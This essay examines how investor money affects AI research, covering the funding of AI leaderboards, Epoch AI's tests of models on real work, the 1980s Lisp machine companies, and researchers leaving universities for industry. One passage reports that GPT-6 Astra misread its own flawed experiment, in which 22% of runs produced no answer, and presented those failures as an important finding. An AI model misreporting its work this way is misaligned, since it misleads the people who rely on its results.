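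Access to the site's data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected that the paper understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. But the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The data came from the votes of unpaid volunteers, and the companies with the most models gained the most from it.

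The Arena then became a company itself. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, in a round that the University of California's investment arm helped to lead (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). By June its paid testing service was bringing in $100 million a year (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October the company raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round that Khosla Ventures, one of OpenAI's first investors, co-led (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

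The money has let Arena test factual accuracy and longer tasks, which a few overworked academics would have struggled to do. But Arena sells tests to AI developers, so it has a reason to keep them happy, and one of its owners would profit if OpenAI did well. There is no evidence that either interest has changed a ranking. Accountants have the same conflict when a company pays for its own audit, so the law sets rules for auditors, but nobody has set similar rules for AI leaderboards.

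### High scores and ordinary work

Epoch AI has tried judging models as an employer would. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a chart, planning research and drafting a short article. Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of a human colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

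Some of the mistakes were serious. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that only checked whether the code ran would have missed the error.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These are weaknesses in judgement, which matters a great deal if AI is to do AI research. But this was a small test at one organisation, judged by its own staff, and some of the standards, such as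 chart style, are partly a matter of taste.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, tests something much simpler. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. At least one model got each question wrong during development. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model counts as consistent on a group only if it answers each variant correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

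The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the consistent measure, because small error rates add up quickly over 16 answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.2% error rate. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70% of the groups (0.978^16). It passed 92.4% because it made most of its errors on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

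About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistent score fell by 42 points on mathematical and procedural questions but by only three on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate benchmark of 2,876 questions, also found that models struggle with visual tasks that people find easy.

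People make mistakes too. A typical person was right 90.8% of the time on the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept. If those errors were independent, a person would get all four variants right only about 68% of the time, even with one try at each. Nobody gave people the full 16-answer test, so the results do not show that people are more consistent than the best models. But the models fail on different kinds of questions than people do, since people did best on pictures and worse on logic.

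The two November studies rank the leading models in opposite orders:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores | About equal | About equal |
| Epoch AI's own work, average score | 65% | 82% |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, single try | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, consistent | 92.4% | 73.7% |

An investor who looked only at the index would think the two companies had made the same progress. Laboratories that each trained for a different one of the other two tests would be working on quite different problems. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 show real progress in adapting to new problems, but a model with that ability can still miscount mugs or misread its own experiment.

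### Which test found the weaknesses first?

Ordinary users probably noticed the visual mistakes first. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting popular social media posts in which people showed new models failing at simple tasks. But a post shows only that a model failed once, and people share the funniest failures. Academics had measured the problem by July 2024, more than two years before *Humanity's First Exam*. Researchers at Auburn University and the University of Alberta found that four leading models averaged less than 60% on tasks such as counting overlapping shapes.

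Sierra, an investor-funded start-up that sells customer service agents, published the consistency measure in June 2024. A shop can't leave refunds to a program that gets them right only nine times out of ten, so Sierra had to know how reliably a model could repeat the same task. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of its test tasks, and had less than a 25% chance of completing a typical retail task eight times in a row. Academic benchmarks had mostly reported average scores, which don't show how consistently a model completes the same task.

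The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, was probably the earliest good test of real work. It gives models freelance projects that clients had paid for, and judges decide whether a client would accept the result. The best model initially succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to have models do his own job, and they failed every task.

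Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests are clearly defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs. AA-Briefcase, from the commercial firm Artificial Analysis, comes closer to real work by making models search through thousands of emails, messages and files. The best model fully solved 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

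Customers therefore supplied the right standard in two of the three cases, and people made the weakness public by publishing their results. Sales figures would not have revealed it. OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled between 2025 and October 2026, because a model that does two thirds of a job can still be worth buying. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have learned of these failures earlier from complaints, but they have not published those complaints.

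### A fair contest between customers and peers

Companies could settle part of the question from their own records. They could list 50 weaknesses that researchers now agree on, and find when a customer first reported each one, when a paper first described it and when a benchmark first measured it. They would also have to count false alarms, since customers who complain about everything would be the first to report many real problems.

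An experiment could test which kind of criticism leads to better research. METR has piloted a suitable method on a smaller question. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

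A laboratory could give 40 small research teams the same model and the same compute for a year. Half, chosen at random, would see customers' complaints and usage data, while the other half would get regular reviews from outside scientists. Independent testers would then score the results on tasks written after the year ended, including some that nobody would currently pay for. If the teams with customer data did better only on tasks like those their customers already did, the experiment would repeat the ArenaHard result on a larger scale. If they also did better on the unfamiliar tasks, the case for peer review as the better guide to general intelligence would be much weaker.

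## Does investor money add to other research or displace it?

A company's progress may partly displace work at other laboratories. When it hires a professor, the field loses the research the professor would have done at the university. Suppose better computers make a company's researchers twice as productive as they would be elsewhere. If all of them would otherwise have done AI research in universities, only half of the company's output adds to the field's total. If half of them would have gone into banking instead, three quarters of it does. The gain could also be temporary, because investors who withdraw suddenly may leave the field weaker than it was before the boom.

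### The MIT laboratory and its two companies

In the 1970s, programmers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built a computer for running programs in Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Ordinary computers had too little memory for large Lisp programs, and many people had to share each one. DARPA paid for almost all of the laboratory's work. By 1980 other laboratories wanted the machine, and 15 to 20 people at MIT were spending most of their time on it, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), a study of early AI companies.

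The programmers agreed that somebody should manufacture the machine but disagreed about how to pay for it. Richard Greenblatt, one of its designers, wanted to run a company himself and fund its growth from sales. Most of his colleagues doubted that he could manage a company and thought a computer maker needed outside capital. They founded Symbolics with Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the laboratory, while Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI).

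Symbolics raised $250,000 from friends and family and then $1.5 million from venture capitalists. LMI sold about a dozen $100,000 machines in its first year, but only 23 in total by the end of 1983. Greenblatt tried to run LMI without investors for about three years before reluctantly accepting them. By late 1985 they had put in $40 million.

Richard Stallman, a programmer at the laboratory, joined neither company. In *The Road to GNU* (1983), he accused Symbolics of hiring "everyone at MIT not welded down". Greenblatt had planned for people to divide their time between LMI and the laboratory, but Symbolics complained of a conflict of interest, and LMI's staff had to leave MIT. The professors and students who remained did not know how to maintain the computers. One of the main machines broke in February 1982, and nobody ever repaired it.

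Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, called this account highly biased. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, he counted only four full-time recruits and one half-time recruit from the laboratory. Phillips puts the number at 14, and the Computer History Museum's *Symbolics advertisement* says more than a dozen MIT programmers worked at Symbolics. Weinreb also argued that the same people would have left the laboratory even if there had been only one company.

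The counts may differ because they cover different groups. Nine of the 20 founders on Weinreb's list came directly from some part of MIT, and three others had worked at the AI laboratory earlier. But losing even five people could do serious damage if they kept everyone else's computers running.

Symbolics also gave the laboratory something in return. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report in *Symbolics, Inc* that most of the company's employees at first kept working at MIT while Symbolics paid their salaries. Symbolics also let the laboratory use all of its software free in exchange for access to the laboratory's machines.

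For about a year the laboratory and both companies shared their improvements to the machine's operating system. In March 1982 Symbolics told MIT that it could use Symbolics' improvements but not pass them to LMI. Weinreb says this was part of the licence that both companies had signed with MIT, and that LMI kept its own changes private too. Stallman responded by writing his own versions of Symbolics' new features, which LMI could use. Weinreb says Stallman also looked at Symbolics' code. Whether or not he did, a very good programmer spent about a year and a half duplicating existing work.

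Stallman then began writing GNU, a free replacement for the Unix operating system, in January 1984, according to O'Reilly, the publisher of a biography of him. GNU started the free software movement, which later gave rise to open source. Most AI laboratories now train their models on Linux systems, which combine Torvalds's work with many GNU programs. Symbolics' investors deserve no credit for this, but it shows that the damage to one laboratory is a poor guide to the long-run effect on the field.

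### The crash of the late 1980s

Symbolics went public in November 1984, and by 1986 it had 58% of the $200 million market for Lisp machines. Four other companies, which the press called the "Gang of Four", sold software for building expert systems. Their founders came mostly from universities, and about 20 Stanford researchers started Teknowledge, one of the four. The president of Inference, another of the four, told the Los Angeles Times that they were bringing "the dawn of the second generation of the computing industry" (*Software Gang Puts 'Experts' in the Office*).

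Within two years all four had lost money and cut staff, according to *Expert systems* by Johnson, Hewett and colleagues. The figures below come from Phillips, Graylin and colleagues and from the trade publication Tech Monitor.

| Company | Before or during the crash | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | $114 million in sales in 1986; over 1,000 staff | $81 million in sales in 1988; later 450 staff; bankrupt in 1993 |
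| Lisp Machines Inc. | 170 staff in 1985 | Bankrupt in 1987 |
| Teknowledge | About $20.5 million in yearly sales; 200 staff | $14 million in sales and a $10 million loss in 1988 |
| IntelliCorp | $22 million in sales in 1989, its last profitable year | Moved away from expert systems |
| Inference | About $30 million of venture capital, raised over several years | Moved into software for call centres; listed in 1995 |
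| Carnegie Group | No profit by 1989 | Recovered by 1992; sold for $35 million in 1998 |

Much of the damage came from cheaper workstations, made by companies such as Sun, that could run Lisp well enough for most purposes and ran a lot of other software too. Customers also wanted expert systems written in ordinary languages, for the computers they already owned. When software companies began to rewrite their products, Symbolics laid off 160 people, or 17% of its staff, according to Tech Monitor. Tech Monitor also reported that Teknowledge cut 60 of its 200 employees after its quarterly sales fell by 31%.

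The companies also depended on taxpayers. Many of Symbolics' customers bought its machines with defence research money, which the government cut in the late 1980s. Graylin and colleagues attribute much of this demand to the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, while Weinreb thinks it came from DARPA more generally. Inference had weaker connections with DARPA than its rivals and had to look for business customers earlier. It built a program that helped American Express decide whether to approve credit card purchases, which returned 45–67% a year from savings in staff time alone. Phillips thinks this search for private customers helped Inference survive.

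Public and private money for AI rose and fell together in the 1980s. Government contracts encouraged investors to back AI companies, and the loss of those contracts made the crash worse. A similar crash could happen today if AI companies earned much of their revenue from start-ups that pay with investors' money.

Symbolics' investors may have made its decline worse. When cash ran short, they forced it to delay or cancel work on a cheaper chip and on software that would have let Lisp programs run on ordinary personal computers. Graylin and colleagues think both projects could have been important to its survival. But they also report that Symbolics had spent heavily on offices, company cars and high salaries, so its managers had helped create the shortage.

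The research that the crash destroyed is harder to identify. Phillips found that in the early 1990s most investors avoided companies that called themselves AI companies, and some good projects probably never started as a result. But many of the ideas survived. According to Weinreb, Lisp influenced later languages such as Java, especially in how they automatically free memory that a program no longer needs. Weinreb left Symbolics in 1988 to start a successful database company.

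The crash also did little visible harm to neural networks, because their main supporters did not depend on these companies. LeCun, for example, joined Bell Labs while the expert-system companies were laying people off. The field was lucky that investors had put most of their money elsewhere, whereas a crash now would hit the companies working on the leading approach.

### Researchers who move to companies

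Companies have hired far more university researchers since then. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI professors from American computer science departments as in 2006.

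These percentages do not show that universities ended up with fewer researchers. In 2004, 79% of new PhDs did not join a company, compared with about 30% in 2020. If the number of graduates grew 2.6-fold over that period, as many stayed out of industry in 2020 as in 2004. High pay may also persuade more students to study AI, which would make investor money partly responsible for any growth in the number of graduates.

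*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked academic papers to American employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers after they changed jobs. The best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. The best-paid 1% of academics earned $392,000, up from $301,000. The gap grew about fivefold.

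Researchers who left universities for good published 65% fewer papers a year on average. They obtained 530% more patents, but from a low base, as their chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only six percentage points. Most of the increase in moves was to companies that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. This suggests that large companies' profits and public shareholders funded this hiring more than venture capital did. The data end before the recent rush into neolabs, so they may understate start-ups' current role.

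The same figures suggest the difference in publishing has widened. Industry employed 48% of the researchers in 2001 and produced about 27% of the papers. By 2019 it employed 68% and produced about 32%. The average industry researcher therefore went from publishing about 40% as many papers as the average academic to about 22%. This comparison is rough, partly because Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside higher education as industry, including government laboratories.

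Someone at Google may discover more and publish less, so a fall in papers does not necessarily mean a fall in research. Akcigit and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and others, which found that scholars who moved to industry produced less novel work. This is some evidence of a real loss, but the study could only cover work that became public.

A professor's departure can also affect students. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital, and Innovation*, studied AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the professors had tenure, came from leading universities or specialized in deep learning. Gofman and Jin think this happened because the students had learned less about AI, and they found little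 sign that a local slump explained the result. If they are right, companies that hire professors reduce the number of start-ups that investors could later fund.

Ahmed also warned, in an interview with Eastwood in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, that fewer academics remain to train the next generation. Joint appointments could reduce this loss of teachers by letting professors work for a company and keep their students, much as Greenblatt had planned for LMI. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) found that professors disagreed about whether joint appointments had become rarer.

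Competition for machines has a similar effect. Canadian academics' demand for GPUs on the national research computers grew 25-fold in under a decade, according to Brookings, and in recent years the system could meet only a fifth of that demand. In beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, Ahmed said that many researchers he interviewed had abandoned lines of work because they could not compete with companies. But without companies' orders, chip makers would have had less reason to improve the chips that universities buy.

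Companies also give universities tools they would struggle to make themselves. Meta and Google developed PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software for building neural networks that academics use widely. Universities have also kept publishing. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found 12,520 AI papers from 2021 and 44,832 from 2025 in a large online archive, and academic institutions still produced the most. Some of the increase may reflect faster writing, since language models now help people write papers.

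Maganur and Kejriwal also found less collaboration between companies and universities than random mixing of authors would produce. If 70% of authors were academics and 30% worked in industry, for example, 42% of random pairs would include one of each (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Some shortfall is normal because people tend to write papers with colleagues in the same building, but it means academics cannot count on joint projects to learn what companies know.

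Whether researchers moving to companies speeds up AI development depends on how speed is measured. A researcher who gets a hundred times more compute at a company will probably help a new capability appear sooner. But the move probably also delays when outsiders can build on the work, because the researcher publishes much less.

### When private money replaces public grants

Displacement can also happen inside a university, if company money replaces a government grant. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) linked grants at 22 American universities to researchers' later papers, patents and jobs. The study looked at large, temporary falls in federal funding for narrow subjects. Any one researcher is unlikely to have caused such a fall, so a change in that researcher's work soon afterwards is probably due to the fall in funding.

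Private funding rose after the federal cuts but made up only part of the loss. The researchers published less, and the missing papers tended to be the more basic and better ones. The researchers were also less likely to start or join young high-technology companies. They patented more, but the additional patents were of lower quality, and private companies more often owned them. This is good evidence that company money is a poor substitute for public grants, at least when the aim is research that others can use. But the evidence covers many subjects besides AI, and because it concerns cuts in federal money, it does not show that company money does harm when a university receives it in addition to its grants.

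The result matters more now because the American government has tried to spend less on research. In 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,500 grants, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut and approved about $8.75 billion for 2026.

In an article on the University of Chicago's website, computer scientists Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann argued against the proposed cuts. They put federal spending on AI research at well under $4 billion a year. Anthropic's $65 billion private round would have covered more than 16 years of that spending. But they see federal and private money as complementary. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on a public collection of protein structures that scientists had built up over decades.

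Willett and Hoffmann also compare yearly returns of 25–40% on federally funded research with 15–27% for the best venture funds. The comparison is misleading because the first figure includes benefits to society, while the second counts only what investors receive. A venture-backed company may benefit society far more than it benefits its investors.

### What booms pay for

An investment boom that ends badly might still speed up research if it pays for ideas that nobody would fund in calmer times. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared American start-ups that received their first venture capital in busy markets with those that received it in quiet ones. Start-ups funded in busy markets were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more on the day they listed and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

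The few successes that investors had in a boom were unusually good, which would be surprising if the investors had merely been careless. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors, even the most experienced venture capitalists, took bigger risks on more original companies.

One reason is that a start-up's first investors have to guess whether anyone will pay for the next round. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing an idea costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of working. If it works, the company needs another $40 million and will then be worth $200 million. If q is the chance that somebody provides the $40 million, the expected gain in millions of dollars is:

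0.1 × q × (200 − 40) − 10 = 16q − 10

In a boom, q might be 90%, and the first investors would expect to gain $4.4 million. In a quiet market, q might be 50%, and they would expect to lose $2 million. The idea is equally good in both cases, but investors would fund the test only in the boom.

This is the best argument that the current boom adds research instead of just moving it around. LeCun and Sutton, for example, might have found it much harder in 2015 to raise money for their alternatives to language models.

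But OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures reported by Axios. Both companies were already large and build similar kinds of models, so their funding rounds are very different from the first investments that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied. A boom that funded 1,000 small experiments would probably produce more new ideas per dollar.

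The large share of investment going to two companies does not prove that others received less as a result. Some of the two companies' backers, such as Amazon and Nvidia, would probably not have divided the same money among small start-ups. Neolabs also raised record amounts in the same period. Competition for staff and chips is more likely to harm others, since a neolab with $300 million has to hire from the same small group of researchers as OpenAI.

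### If investors withdrew now

Anthropic's accounts show most clearly what a leading AI company would have to cut in a crash. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47% from the previous quarter, compared with growth of about 144% the quarter before.

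Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit the quarter before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that holders can convert into shares. The operating loss, which was only about 3% of revenue, is a better measure of how the business is running. By comparison, Symbolics had losses of up to a fifth of its sales when it laid off 160 people.

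Anthropic could therefore probably keep its present business going without new investors, as long as its customers stayed. A bigger problem is its spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If revenue grew by 10% a quarter, Anthropic would take less than five years to bring in that much, before paying for anything else. At 47% a quarter, it would take two years, but quarterly revenue would have to reach about $370 billion, more than any company earns now.

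A fall in share prices alone would not cancel these contracts, but it would make it harder for Anthropic to raise the money to honour them. Suppliers that had built data centres for Anthropic might have trouble repaying their own loans. Investors can change their minds quickly. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios, shares in SpaceX, which has a large AI division, were 49% below their peak and 15% below their IPO price.

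If investors cut their funding, neolabs would probably close first, since few have disclosed any revenue. Some of the most original research would then stop before anyone knew whether it worked. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably postpone their largest training runs and data centres, and give more of their compute to paying customers. Many developers of open-weight models would lose funding too. Charitable funding could also shrink, because most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares.

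Much would survive. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using and adapting it, and published methods would remain available. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could still fund research with revenue from their other businesses, though their shareholders might want them to spend less. Data centres would still exist under new owners, who might rent them out cheaply. If the price of an hour on a GPU fell by three quarters, a university could run four times as many experiments on the same grant. This would help most in the first few years, before newer chips made the old ones expensive to run by comparison.

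Researchers would be the most valuable thing left over. Some would stay with the surviving companies, as others did in the 1990s, and some might return to universities once industry salaries fell. But universities would need money to hire them and pay for their experiments. If Congress had accepted the White House's proposed cut for 2026, the National Science Foundation would have had less than half its old budget to help with this.
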